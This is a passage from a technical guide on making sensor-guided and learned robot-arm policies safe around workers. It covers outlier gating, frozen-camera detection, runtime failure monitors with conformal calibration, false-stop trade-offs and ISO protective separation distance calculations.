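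A threshold of 25 would have accepted the first reading of the grab and still rejected the reflection, but it would also accept false readings up to 12.5 cm from the prediction. Another remedy is to increase the uncertainty after each rejection, because the predicted hand position becomes less reliable without an accepted reading. If the standard deviation rises to 20 cm, the second reading of the grab scores 2.25 and the program resumes tracking the hand after a delay of 0.1 s. With either remedy, the builder should base the uncertainty on how suddenly people can move, because basing it on recordings of calm work makes the gate too narrow.

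The gate alone should also not determine whether the arm may move. If a doubtful reading suggests that something may be closer than predicted, the gate can keep the reading out of the track while the safety layer still slows the arm. If a doubtful reading places the hand farther away, the safety layer can wait before acting on it, since ignoring it only makes the arm move a little slower than it could.

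A gate has trouble catching an error that grows slowly. If the camera's measured distance drifts by 1 cm per reading and the prediction follows, each reading scores only about 0.16. After four seconds the measured distance is wrong by 40 cm, but the gate has not rejected any readings.

In *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared a constant error with noise in the joint sensors of a simulated arm that drilled and welded near two hands. They counted a safety violation each time they recorded the tool within 20 cm of a hand. Runs with a constant error in one joint produced 2,494 violations, and runs with noise produced none, because the path planner usually could not plan with noisy data and the arm waited or skipped a step. A filter that removed only noise would therefore not have prevented any of the violations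 in this setup, though a different planner might react less safely to noise.

### Agreement with a second sensor

A second sensor can reveal slow drift in the first if the cause of the drift doesn't affect both. In the cell, the software can compare the distances to the worker's legs measured by the camera and the scanner, allowing for each sensor's error and the time between the two measurements. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 10 cm in 50 ms, so poorly synchronised measurements can look like a sensor fault.

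Sensors can also disagree when both are right. When the worker leans in over the bench, the scanner measures an empty plane while the camera records a head and arms. If the software stopped the arm only when both sensors agreed, it would discard the camera's detection. One sensor's detection should be enough to slow or stop the arm, but the arm should return to full speed only when every relevant sensor reports free space.

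Relying on the learned policy to resolve conflicts between sensors is risky. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six robot models, each with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Altering one view to contradict the other reduced average success from 92–99% to 51–70%. Contradictions about an object's position or existence reduced success the most. Two models were also tested on a real arm, with the target hidden from the fixed camera but visible to the wrist camera. One succeeded in 3 of 20 trials across two tasks, and the other in none. These tests measured task success rather than danger to people, but they give no reason to expect a policy to resolve contradictions by itself.

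### The frozen image

A frozen camera can pass the first three checks. If the driver attaches a new timestamp to the same old frame each time, the message looks fresh, and its distances are possible and don't jump between frames.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen images with black ones, using two vision-language-action policies. The table gives the results for one policy, π0.5, in simulation when the wrist camera failed at the start of the task.

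| | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 21.3% | 0% |
| Time in contact with objects other than the target | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Episodes with more than 100 N of force for at least 0.25 s | 0% | 36.0% |

A frozen image was worse because the policy kept reacting to a scene that no longer existed. For the first second, its commands pointed in almost the same direction as with a working camera, but after 2.5 seconds the similarity had disappeared. A monitor that checked only the commands would therefore have had little to detect until the arm was already acting on outdated information.

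On a real arm, π0.5 failed all ten trials when the wrist camera's image was black and all ten when it was frozen. When the fault was in the fixed camera instead, it succeeded in nine of ten trials with a black image and five of ten with a frozen one. Unlike the simulated arm, the real one did not consistently move closer to its joint limits when the image froze, so the force figures may not carry over to real robots either.

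The fifth check can catch a frozen image because the robot's joint sensors are independent of the camera. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the joint angles to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should have moved. If the gripper has moved 10 cm but appears in the same place, the image is probably old. In simulation, the system detected the freeze and halted the arm in all 2,000 episodes with frozen images. After detection, the arm carried out two more small commands on average, compared with 259 without the halt.

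In another test, when every image was three frames late, a simpler safeguard based on image age and repeated frames kept the arm on hold, and success fell to zero. The unprotected policy still succeeded 76% of the time, and Yu and colleagues raised this to 86% by estimating the delay and correcting for it. Holding still is safe for a fixed arm, but operators will not keep a safeguard for long if it stops all work.

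When the arm is still, comparing the image with the joint readings cannot reveal a frozen image, because a live one may not change either. Real images usually contain some random noise, so two identical frames in a row are suspicious. The builder can also place a small light in the camera's view and make it blink in a changing pattern. If the pattern in the image doesn't match, the arm should not start.

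### Responding to a rejected reading

After rejecting a reading, the system still has to control the arm. Each of the usual responses relies on an assumption about the space the sensor failed to measure.

| Response | Assumption | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the reading | The other readings are enough | Isolated points among many valid neighbours |
| Keep the last value | Nothing important has changed | A few hundredths of a second, with growing uncertainty |
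| Rely on another sensor | It covers the same space and is working | A second sensor that the builder has qualified for the task |
| Treat the space as occupied | A person could be there | The normal choice wherever people have access |
| Stop | No safe movement remains | Loss of a sensor on which a safety function depends |

Keeping the last sensor value makes the arm move smoothly, but the robot is then acting on old data, so the builder has to limit how long the value remains valid.

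Another sensor is useful only if the software can work with it alone. In *LIBERO-VPro*, the six models succeeded in only 10% to 29% of episodes when one camera view was unavailable. Suh and colleagues tried replacing the policy's internal representation of the faulty image with the average representation of the training images. When the fixed camera's image was black, this raised success from 23% to 65%, but it also raised the share of episodes in which the robot displaced other objects from 6.7% to 13.3%. A substitute can therefore help a robot complete more tasks and still make it less safe. Possibly the policy moved the robot less when the image was black, but treated the average as a real view.

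Treating the space as occupied often lets work continue, because the arm can slow down or use another part of the cell. If large parts of the image are missing, the arm has to stop. Stopping is harmless for the cell's arm in most positions, but not for every robot.

### A hand close to the camera

A filter that discards implausible readings can also discard real readings of a person. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) used neural networks and a depth camera to slow a robot arm near people. Errors in stereo matching sometimes produced distances close to zero, so their software ignores every depth value below a threshold. They don't give the threshold, but in their accuracy tests they counted depths below 0.5 m as failed detections.

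Suppose the threshold is 0.5 m and a worker holds a hand 0.3 m from the camera. The distances on the hand are correct, but the software deletes them all. What happens next depends on the method:

- One method uses the nearest remaining point on the body. If this is the elbow at 0.55 m, the worker seems 25 cm farther from the camera than they are.
- Another method averages the remaining depths in a small window around each joint. If the window lies entirely on the hand, no value remains. If it includes some background 1.5 m away, the hand takes on the distance of the background.

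The hand also blocks the sensor's view. A hand 10 cm wide and 0.3 m from the sensor hides a strip 50 cm wide at 1.5 m, which is enough to conceal another person.

The danger depends on where the camera is. If it hangs from the ceiling, a hand in front of it is probably far from the arm, and the blocked view is the main problem. If it sits beside the gripper, the software deletes the hand that the arm is about to hit. Bricher and Müller report no test of this case. They present their system as a feasibility study and call for plausibility checks with several cameras before anyone uses it in production.

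The threshold is reasonable, but the software should mark points that fail it as unknown instead of deleting them. It can then ignore a few isolated unknown points and slow or stop the arm if many form a patch. With a focal length of 670 pixels, a 10 cm hand at 0.3 m is about 220 pixels wide, so it is hard to confuse with a scattered matching error. The same risk exists in Nav2's collision monitor, which has an optional filter for points close to the sensor. The filter is off by default, but the example configuration removes everything within 0.2 m of the depth camera.

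### Waiting for confirmation

Many false readings last for only one frame, so a system can wait until several frames show the same thing before it reacts. At 30 frames per second, three frames take 100 ms, during which the cell's arm travels 10 cm at full speed. If a person appears just after one frame, the next frame captures them up to 33 ms later, and confirmation by two more adds 67 ms.

The benefit can be large. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in one frame in 1,000, detects a person in 90% of the frames that contain one, and its errors are independent from frame to frame.

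| Frames needed to trigger a stop | False stops | Chance of detecting a person within three frames |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 108 an hour | 99.9% |
| Two out of three | About one every five hours | 97.2% |
| Three in a row | About one a year | 72.9% |

The two-out-of-three rule is a much better compromise here than the three-in-a-row rule. But real errors are rarely independent. Glare can last for minutes and cause false stops under every rule, and a network that misses a kneeling worker in one frame will probably miss the same worker in the next.

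Safety scanners also let users choose how many scans to require before the scanner responds. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* gives response times from 60 ms with two scans to 480 ms with sixteen. SICK lists 80 ms for two scans, 120 ms for three and 640 ms for sixteen for one of its scanners. Requiring more scans prevents stops caused by insects or welding sparks, but the added delay can make the scanner miss a person. If the scanner monitors a vertical plane at an entrance, a body part 15 cm thick moving at 1.6 m/s crosses the plane in 94 ms, so a scanner that needs 120 ms might not react at all.

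The delay before an alarm should always be stated in milliseconds, because frames can differ in length. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm after three frames in a row exceed its threshold. For one of the policies it monitors, each frame covers ten robot steps, so three frames cover thirty.

### False stops and disabled protection

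Safety scanners trigger a stop when bright light could be hiding someone. A much stronger laser would reduce these stops, but eye-safety rules limit its power. Hochleitner writes that unnecessary stops reduce productivity and cause troubleshooting work, and that having fewer of them makes people less likely to mute or manipulate the scanner. He gives no measurements, and he works for a company that sells scanners with fewer false stops. Still, a worker who loses two minutes to each of ten false stops in a shift has a reason to tape over a sensor or ask a technician to shrink its field, since either can save 20 minutes.

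The builder should therefore set limits on delay and missed detections before trying to reduce false stops. The available distance determines the longest permissible delay, and the risk assessment determines how many missed detections are acceptable. Within those limits, the builder chooses the settings that cause the fewest false stops. If there are still too many, the builder should shade the window, clean the cover, move the scanner or give the arm more room rather than relax the limits. Relaxing them would allow longer delays or more missed detections, which nobody would notice until a person got hurt.

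The arm can also react in stages, slowing down at the first suspicious frame and stopping if a second one confirms it, so a single false reading delays the arm by only a fraction of a second. Releasing the arm should take longer than stopping it. The Keyence scanner, for example, takes 125 ms longer to allow movement again than to trigger a stop.

After commissioning, the robot cell should record the cause of every stop along with the sensor data. If most stops happen at four in the afternoon, sunlight is probably interfering with the sensors, and a window blind will help more than a new threshold.

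## Detecting situations the model was not trained for

An accurate image of an unfamiliar scene passes every plausibility check, so the robot needs another way to detect that its learned policy may not handle the scene. How much a policy's performance drops depends on what has changed. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested a real arm that picks a carrot from a moving conveyor. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, dimmed the room around a small real arm. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, ran two policies in altered simulated scenes, and *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) corrupted the camera images of a simulated arm.

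| Change | Policy | Success in familiar conditions | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot in an unfamiliar place or at an unfamiliar angle | One policy, real arm | 24 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Room light cut from about 520 to 45 lux | Four policies, real arm | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Mixed changes to scene, camera, light and wording | π0, simulated | 96% | 64% |
| The same mixed changes | OpenVLA, simulated | 82% | 29% |
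| Strongest of four levels of image corruption | π0.5, simulated | 98% | 0.3% |

A policy can fail completely when objects are in new positions. In a second task on the carrot robot, the policy failed all ten trials with the object in a new position but succeeded in 30 of the other 40. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports 0% success on all five simulated tasks after two objects swapped places, although the policy did well in the familiar layout.

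Moving a camera can harm performance similarly. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a real robot handling a headphone stand succeeded in only 5 of 30 trials with the camera in a position not used in training. A training method designed for this problem raised that to 14. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that policies tested in simulation tolerate some movement of a fixed camera but usually need the wrist camera close to its original position. In the example cell, a bent camera bracket on the gripper could therefore affect the robot more than a new lamp.

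Policies often cope well with changes in light. RoboLab's policies kept 90–100% success when the light intensity changed by a factor of 500. Cowling's test is weak evidence of how policies handle dark images, because the cameras' automatic exposure probably compensated for the dark. Average image brightness fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. With 40 trials per condition, Cowling also could not rule out a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate.

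Performance can drop suddenly. As the image corruption increased, π0.5 succeeded in 98%, 99%, 97%, 64% and finally 0.3% of runs. A builder who tested only the first two levels of corruption would have concluded that corruption didn't affect performance.

### What a runtime monitor can measure

Most runtime monitors raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. They differ mainly in what the score measures.

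**Distance from the training data.** A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers, called features, and similar scenes produce similar lists. This type of monitor measures how far the current features are from those of familiar scenes. It needs no examples of failure, but it detects unfamiliar scenes rather than failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* tested three such monitors on two simulated robots closing a box. In unfamiliar conditions, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three monitors raised an alarm in every successful run.

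The builder can train several models, or sample several movements from one policy, and measure how much they **disagree**. A wide spread may mean that the policy is unsure, or that there are two good ways around an obstacle, left or right. In the box test, the spread of the sampled movements alone revealed only 26% of failures.

**Inconsistency over time.** This monitor compares each new plan with the previous one. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right may hit it.

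A robot arm can also fail without moving erratically, by stalling or by putting a part in the wrong place. To detect these failures, a second model checks the video for whether the task is progressing.

The monitor predicts the situation that the policy's proposed movement will lead to, and scores that situation before the arm moves.

A monitor can also learn to recognise failure directly. Engineers record successful and failed runs, then train a small network, called a probe, to distinguish between them using the policy's internal features or the images.

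### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses runs that went well to set an alarm threshold with a known false-alarm rate. It works whatever the distribution of the scores. The builder records the highest score in each of *n* successful runs and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most *α*, the threshold is the score in position

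*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the builder of the example cell records 19 successful handovers and accepts false alarms in 10% of handovers. Then *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If the five highest scores are 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.55, the threshold is 0.41.

If the next successful handover is comparable with the first 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a 2 in 20 chance of happening.

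By the same reasoning, the builder needs at least 19 successful runs to limit false alarms to 5% of runs, and at least 99 to limit them to 1%. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest recorded score allows false alarms in one run out of 11, or 9%.

The calculation limits false alarms in successful runs but does not limit missed failures. A similar guarantee for missed failures would require a representative set of failed runs, which is hard to collect when failures are rare and unacceptable to collect when they injure people.

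The false-alarm limit also has to apply to the whole run. Scores often rise at certain moments, such as when the gripper touches a part, so many monitors use a threshold that changes during the run. If the builder calibrates each moment separately at 10%, a successful run has many chances to exceed the threshold, and far more than 10% of successful runs may cause an alarm. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing scores 0.5. One part of its monitor scored 0.74 with thresholds set for whole runs and 0.62 with thresholds set for each moment. Combining monitors has a similar effect. If either of two alarms can stop the arm and each has a 10% limit, up to 20% of successful runs may be stopped.

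### Why the guarantee weakens in new conditions

The next run has to be comparable with the calibration runs, and in new conditions it may not be. Suppose the builder calibrated the cell by day, and dim light at night adds 0.10 to every score without affecting the handovers. The five highest scores from the example would rise to between 0.43 and 0.65, all above the threshold of 0.41. If the other 14 stay below it, 5 of 19 harmless handovers would cause an alarm, or 26% instead of 10%. New conditions can also lower the scores of failing runs, so that the monitor misses them.

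The builder installs the monitor to deal with changed conditions, but its guarantee no longer applies once conditions change. Rajaprakash and colleagues try to reduce this problem by deliberately altering scenes and using the resulting runs for training and calibration. They state that this does not restore the formal guarantee for arbitrary changes.

### Detecting erratic plans and stalled tasks

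*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* combines two of these approaches in a monitor called Sentinel. Its fast part looks for erratic plans:

1. The policy plans a series of steps, carries out the first few and then plans again. If it plans 16 steps and carries out 8, the old and new plans overlap for 8 steps.
2. The monitor samples many possible plans each time and measures how much the two sets differ over the overlap. Comparing two single plans would not work, because they can differ by chance.
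3. It adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the threshold.

A stalled arm can still have consistent plans, so a separate, slower check looks for lack of progress. A vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the robot as failing or not. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which may be acceptable for a stalled arm but is too slow to prevent a collision.

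Sentinel's two parts complement each other. In simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed by not making progress, the fast part alone caught 44% of failures, and both parts together caught 93%. In a real test, a mobile robot pushed a chair into place. After calibration on ten successful runs, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

Catching ten out of ten failures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would still catch ten in a row about one time in 20. The alarms came an average of 9.6 seconds into the run, and according to the thesis, Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

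The fast part has also done worse elsewhere. In the chair experiments it caught 80% of failures and raised no false alarm in 90% of successful runs, a balanced accuracy of 0.85. When Liu and colleagues ran it on a real two-armed robot, it scored between 0.55 and 0.72, depending on the task. The policies and tasks differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a builder should not expect one robot's figures to hold on another. The chair experiments date from 2024, and a current vision-language model might well judge progress better and faster.

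### Learning from failed runs

SAFECAST uses a probe that reads the policy's internal features at every step and estimates the risk that the run will fail. An earlier monitor, SAFE, works the same way but learns only from ordinary runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained SAFECAST on runs with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions. For example, they put a soft toy beside the cube the arm had to pick up. They reran the policy in each altered scene because the changes could also affect its movements.

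They tested the monitor in simulation and on a real Franka arm, using new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The table gives F1 scores averaged over a range of thresholds. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | An alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
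| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The altered scenes helped in all four cases. But with π0 on the real arm, a device that always raises an alarm would have had a higher F1 score than SAFECAST. Such a device is useless, and it would score well only because the policy failed in more than half of the test runs. Still, the comparison shows that SAFECAST missed many failures. A monitor with an F1 of 0.54 and no false alarms catches only 37% of failures. F1 also doesn't measure how early the alarm comes.

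When the altered scenes also included changes in lighting, table texture and grammar, the monitor generally had lower F1 scores than with distracting objects and simple rewording alone. Builders therefore need to test whether each added type of change improves the monitor.

ReAP has two parts, either of which can raise the alarm. The first scores the current camera images for signs of failure, such as a tipped mug. The second uses the policy's proposed movement to predict the image features up to ten steps ahead, and scores the prediction in the same way. To check that the second part used the proposed movement, Liu and colleagues gave it movements from other runs of the same task, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

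They trained ReAP on 300 simulated runs, calibrated it on 50 successful ones and tested it on 150 others for each of two policies. These are the results at one threshold setting:

| Policy | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 62 of 75 (83%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| π0 | 51 of 60 (85%) | 3 of 90 (3%) |

Each part had a target false-alarm rate of 15%, so their combined rate could reach 30%, and with OpenVLA it nearly did. In that test, the second part caught 17 failures that the first part missed, including one in which the gripper turned too far while grasping.

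Averaged over several threshold settings, the alarm came before the start of the failure by about 8% of the run's length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. Failed runs lasted 535 steps, so the alarm came about 43 and 24 steps early, which would be roughly two seconds and one second at 20 steps a second. These averages leave out missed failures, and they are approximate because an AI model estimated when each failure began.

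On the real two-armed robot, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. The first part took about 10 milliseconds per check, and the second added about 14 milliseconds to the policy's own computing time. ReAP recognised many failures, but the system only recorded the alarms and never changed the robot's movement, so the experiment did not test whether stopping or replanning after an alarm would have prevented them.

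### How often false alarms would stop the cell

At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per check produces 360 false alarms an hour. If they are spread evenly, the arm stops every ten seconds. Successive images look alike, so the false alarms will probably come in clusters, but they still add up to 36 seconds of alarm an hour.

Conformal calibration for whole runs gives a more useful figure, the false alarm rate per handover. A cell that completes a handover every 20 seconds makes 180 an hour, so a 5% rate causes nine false alarms an hour. If a worker needs two minutes to restart the arm each time, the average handover takes 26 seconds instead of 20.

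For one false alarm per eight-hour shift, or 1,440 handovers, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.07%. Calibration would need at least 1,439 successful handovers, which the builder could feasibly record in about eight hours. But the threshold would then be the highest score in all those runs, and many real failures would score below it.

If failures are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good monitor. Suppose the policy fails in one handover out of 1,000 and the monitor performs as well as ReAP did with π0. In 1,000 handovers, the monitor would raise about 33 false alarms and have an 85% chance of catching the one failure, so about one alarm in 40 would be real.

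### Unfamiliar, failing and dangerous

An unfamiliar input can be harmless. In Cowling's test, the front camera's images were 47% more saturated than the training images in normal light but closely matched them in dim light. A monitor that measured colour could have kept raising alarms in normal light, even though no policy did measurably worse there.

A familiar scene can be dangerous, as when the second worker, in ordinary overalls, reaches across the arm's path. An instruction may also be unfamiliar even when the scene is not. Rajaprakash and colleagues told π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, after it had learned to put the bowl on the plate. Success fell from over 90% to between 50% and 60%. A monitor that compares only images with the training data would have little to detect, since the objects were the usual ones. In the cell, a worker who says "don't give me the part yet"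 could cause the same problem.

Monitors that learn from failed runs also depend on which failures their training data includes. When Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on three tasks it had not been trained on, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.68, compared with 0.77 on familiar tasks, even though its thresholds had been calibrated on the new tasks. The other monitors they tested did no better.

The most important limit is that all three monitors predict whether the task will fail, not whether someone will get hurt. The researchers labelled a run as successful if, for example, the plates ended up in a stack. Dropping a part into an empty bin would count as a failure even though it endangers no one. If an arm brushed past a worker's face and then delivered the part, the run would count as a success, and ReAP's training would give every moment of it a risk of zero. With enough such runs in the training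 data, the monitor would learn that passing close to a face is normal.

A builder could instead label runs by the smallest distance to a person or the highest contact force. This would make the score more relevant to safety, but the monitor would still learn only from the near misses in its data. Tasks with chairs, bowls, cloth and plates don't show how well any of these monitors would predict harm to a person.

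### What an alarm can trigger in the example cell

Given these error rates, an alarm should only trigger protective responses, such as slowing the arm, cancelling a movement or asking for help. The absence of an alarm should never allow a higher speed, a smaller scanner field or an earlier restart. A missed failure then leaves the existing protection intact, as with a network that can only add stops.

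The response can also depend on the type of alarm, with less disruptive responses for frequent alarms. The speeds and times in this table are examples that the builder would have to adjust.

| Alarm | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The image is unlike the training data | Slow the arm to 0.25 m/s and save the image | A few seconds |
| The monitor predicts that the proposed movement will fail | Reject the movement and ask the policy for another, once | A fraction of a second |
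| Successive plans contradict each other | Hand control to the fallback controller and cancel the handover | One handover |
| No progress for 20 seconds | Stop the task and call the worker | About a minute of work |
| Alarms in far more handovers than during calibration | Take the policy out of use until an engineer has found the cause | Hours of production |

When the arm cancels a handover, it can put the part on a tray for the worker to pick up later if the way to the tray is clear. A walking humanoid would also need a monitor that checks whether it can still stop without falling.

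The last row of the table may be the most useful, because a single alarm is weak evidence but a sudden rise in alarms can reveal a bent camera bracket, a new glove colour or a change of lamps. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment what each alert triggers immediately, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause. In the cell, the engineer would compare the saved images with the training images, repeat some handovers with a dummy hand in place of the worker's, and then either undo the change or retrain the policy. After retraining, the engineer has to recalibrate the threshold because the old scores came from a different policy.

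## Calculating the time and distance needed to react

An alarm protects the worker only if the arm slows down before the two meet. The reaction time is the longest the robot can take to start braking after a person becomes detectable, and the stopping time is how long it then takes to come to a standstill. These times and the speeds of the person and robot determine the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* recommends keeping this distance as short as possible so that the robot doesn't slow down when it could have kept working. A builder can shorten it safely by making the system respond faster, using better sensors or running the arm more slowly.

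### From a person appearing to the start of braking

Suppose the builder of the example cell uses the depth camera and a person-detecting network to slow the arm. The program finishes processing each image before it takes the next. The times below are assumed for a moderately fast system.

| Stage | Person appears just before an image | Person appears just after an image |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 0 ms | 120 ms |
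| Capture and transfer the image | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Detect the person | 75 ms | 75 ms |
| Calculate the distance and decide | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| Send the command to the arm | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Start braking | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Total | 180 ms | 300 ms |

In the right-hand column, the program spends 120 ms processing an image that doesn't show the person. It then captures one that does and spends another 120 ms processing it. The reaction time is therefore 300 ms, although the system often reacts faster. Bricher and Müller saw the same effect on a real arm, where delays were longest when the event came directly after the camera had captured an image.

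The builder can shorten the wait between images by capturing new ones while the network is still working on earlier ones. The network then limits the rate to one image every 75 ms, and the reaction time falls to 255 ms. Each image still takes just as long to process, so a buyer can't tell how old a result is from a supplier's figure of 30 frames a second.

A missed detection adds another cycle. If the network misses the worker in one image and detects them in the next, the reaction time in the table rises from 300 to 420 ms. Waiting for a second image to confirm the detection also adds 120 ms.

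### Putting a limit on the worst case

If people appear at random moments, the average delay in the table is 240 ms. A builder who used this figure would leave too little distance in half of all approaches. The distance has to cover the worst case because someone who walks up to the arm hundreds of times a week will eventually do so just after the camera has captured an image.

Measurements alone may miss the worst case. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that a builder who measures the overall response time has to use the highest of ten results. If the conditions stay the same, the next measurement has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all ten, by the ranking argument behind conformal calibration. The excess may be only a millisecond, but it could be far larger on a computer that also runs other programs. ISO therefore notes that the response time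 typically includes a tolerance for measurement uncertainty and for influences such as friction.

A timer in the safety controller can limit the delay even if the camera's computer can't guarantee one. In the cell, the controller should receive a result every 120 ms. The builder could make it stop the arm if no new result has arrived for 150 ms. If a person appears just after an image and the next result never comes, braking then starts after 330 ms at the latest:

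- The result from the image without the person reaches the controller after 140 ms.
- The timer runs out 150 ms later.
- The arm needs another 40 ms to start braking.

Each result must also include the time its image was taken. Otherwise, a new message based on an old image would restart the timer. With this protection, the builder would use 330 ms in the distance calculation instead of 300 ms. The timer can't help when the network delivers its result on time but fails to detect the person.

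### The separation formula

ISO/TS 15066 gives the protective separation distance as

*S* = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *S*_h | Distance the person covers during the reaction time and the stopping time |
| *S*_r | Distance the robot covers during the reaction time |
| *S*_s | Distance the robot covers while braking |
| *C* | Distance a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it |
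| *Z*_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position |
| *Z*_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position |

The formula counts the robot as moving at full speed only until it starts to brake, but it counts the person as moving until the robot stops, because people keep walking while the robot brakes. If the person's speed isn't measured, the builder assumes they are moving towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

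In the example cell, the arm moves at 1.0 m/s and takes 0.3 s to stop. If it brakes steadily, its average speed while stopping is 0.5 m/s, so *S*_s is 0.15 m. The builder allows 0.2 m for *C*, *Z*_d and *Z*_r together. If the system takes 100 ms to react, the worker walks 0.64 m in the 0.4 s before the arm stops, and the arm moves 0.10 m before it starts to brake.

| Reaction time | *S*_h | *S*_r | *S*_s | *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r | *S* |
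|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| 300 ms | 0.96 m | 0.30 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 1.61 m |
| 800 ms | 1.76 m | 0.80 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 2.91 m |

The person and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s until braking starts, so every extra 100 ms of delay adds 0.26 m to the required distance. With the timer's 330 ms limit, the required distance is 1.69 m. Using the average delay of 240 ms would give 1.45 m, 16 cm less than the 300 ms case requires.

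Slowing the arm in advance shortens the distance, but it can't make up for a slow reaction. The next table is for an arm that always brakes at the same rate, so it stops sooner from a lower speed.

| Arm speed | *S* at 100 ms | *S* at 300 ms | *S* at 800 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.09 m | 1.61 m | 2.91 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m | 1.11 m | 2.16 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.51 m | 0.88 m | 1.81 m |

With a reaction time of 800 ms, even the slowest arm needs 1.81 m of separation, because the person covers 1.28 m before the arm starts to brake. A worker can't take a part from an arm that far away, so the arm must stand still for the handover or move slowly enough to meet the limits on contact force.

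### Fixed and moving safety zones

The builder can measure the distance from the arm's current position or from the edge of everything it can reach. The formula above is for the first method. The second doesn't need a term for the arm's movement, because the arm can't leave the area the builder already treats as dangerous. The fixed zone has to extend 0.84 m beyond the arm's reach at a reaction time of 100 ms (0.64 m for the person's walking plus the 0.2 m allowance), and 1.96 m at 800 ms.

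If the arm can reach 0.8 m in every direction, the fixed zone covers about 8 m² of floor in the first case and 24 m² in the second. A slow sensor can therefore require more floor space than the workstation. A moving zone lets people come closer when the arm is on the far side of the cell, but it needs a sensor that measures people's positions and reliable data on the arm's position.

People working beside a robot also need to know where its safety zone is. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people assembled parts beside a virtual robot with an invisible safety zone. They entered a box-shaped zone more often than a spherical one, especially at the box's edges. A warning area around the zone reduced these intrusions, but lines on the floor did not help people judge where the zone was higher up. If a robot needs a long separation distance, its builder can therefore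 avoid some stops by warning people before they reach the zone.

### How fast people approach

The standards give two approach speeds, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. According to Pilz, a builder calculates with 2.0 m/s first. If the result is more than 0.5 m, the builder may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, but the distance may not go below 0.5 m. All the distances for the cell at 1.0 m/s are well above 0.5 m, so the walking speed applies.

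In DGUV's test, 20 people each completed 40 work cycles at one simulated workstation, and their movements confirmed both speeds. This is useful support for assembly work, but the test can't show how fast someone moves when a part falls or a colleague shouts. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.80 m during a 0.3 s reaction time and the 0.3 s stop, instead of the 0.96 m in the table. The extra 0.84 m is more than half of the whole separation distance. The standard speeds don't cover running, so the builder has to prevent it or allow more distance.

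Slow movement can also be dangerous if it keeps a person out of the sensor's view, because the reaction then never starts, however fast the electronics are. DGUV asked 43 pupils aged 14 or over to crawl under a detection zone. When the zone was 300 mm above the floor, 41 succeeded. Of those 41, 30 also succeeded at 250 mm, but only one did at 200 mm. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 accordingly limits the height to 200 mm for devices that only detect whole-body access, and allows 300 mm only if the risk assessment justifies it.

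### What ISO 13855:2024 changes

The new edition arranges the calculation differently. Pilz gives the general formula as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*_DS + *Z*

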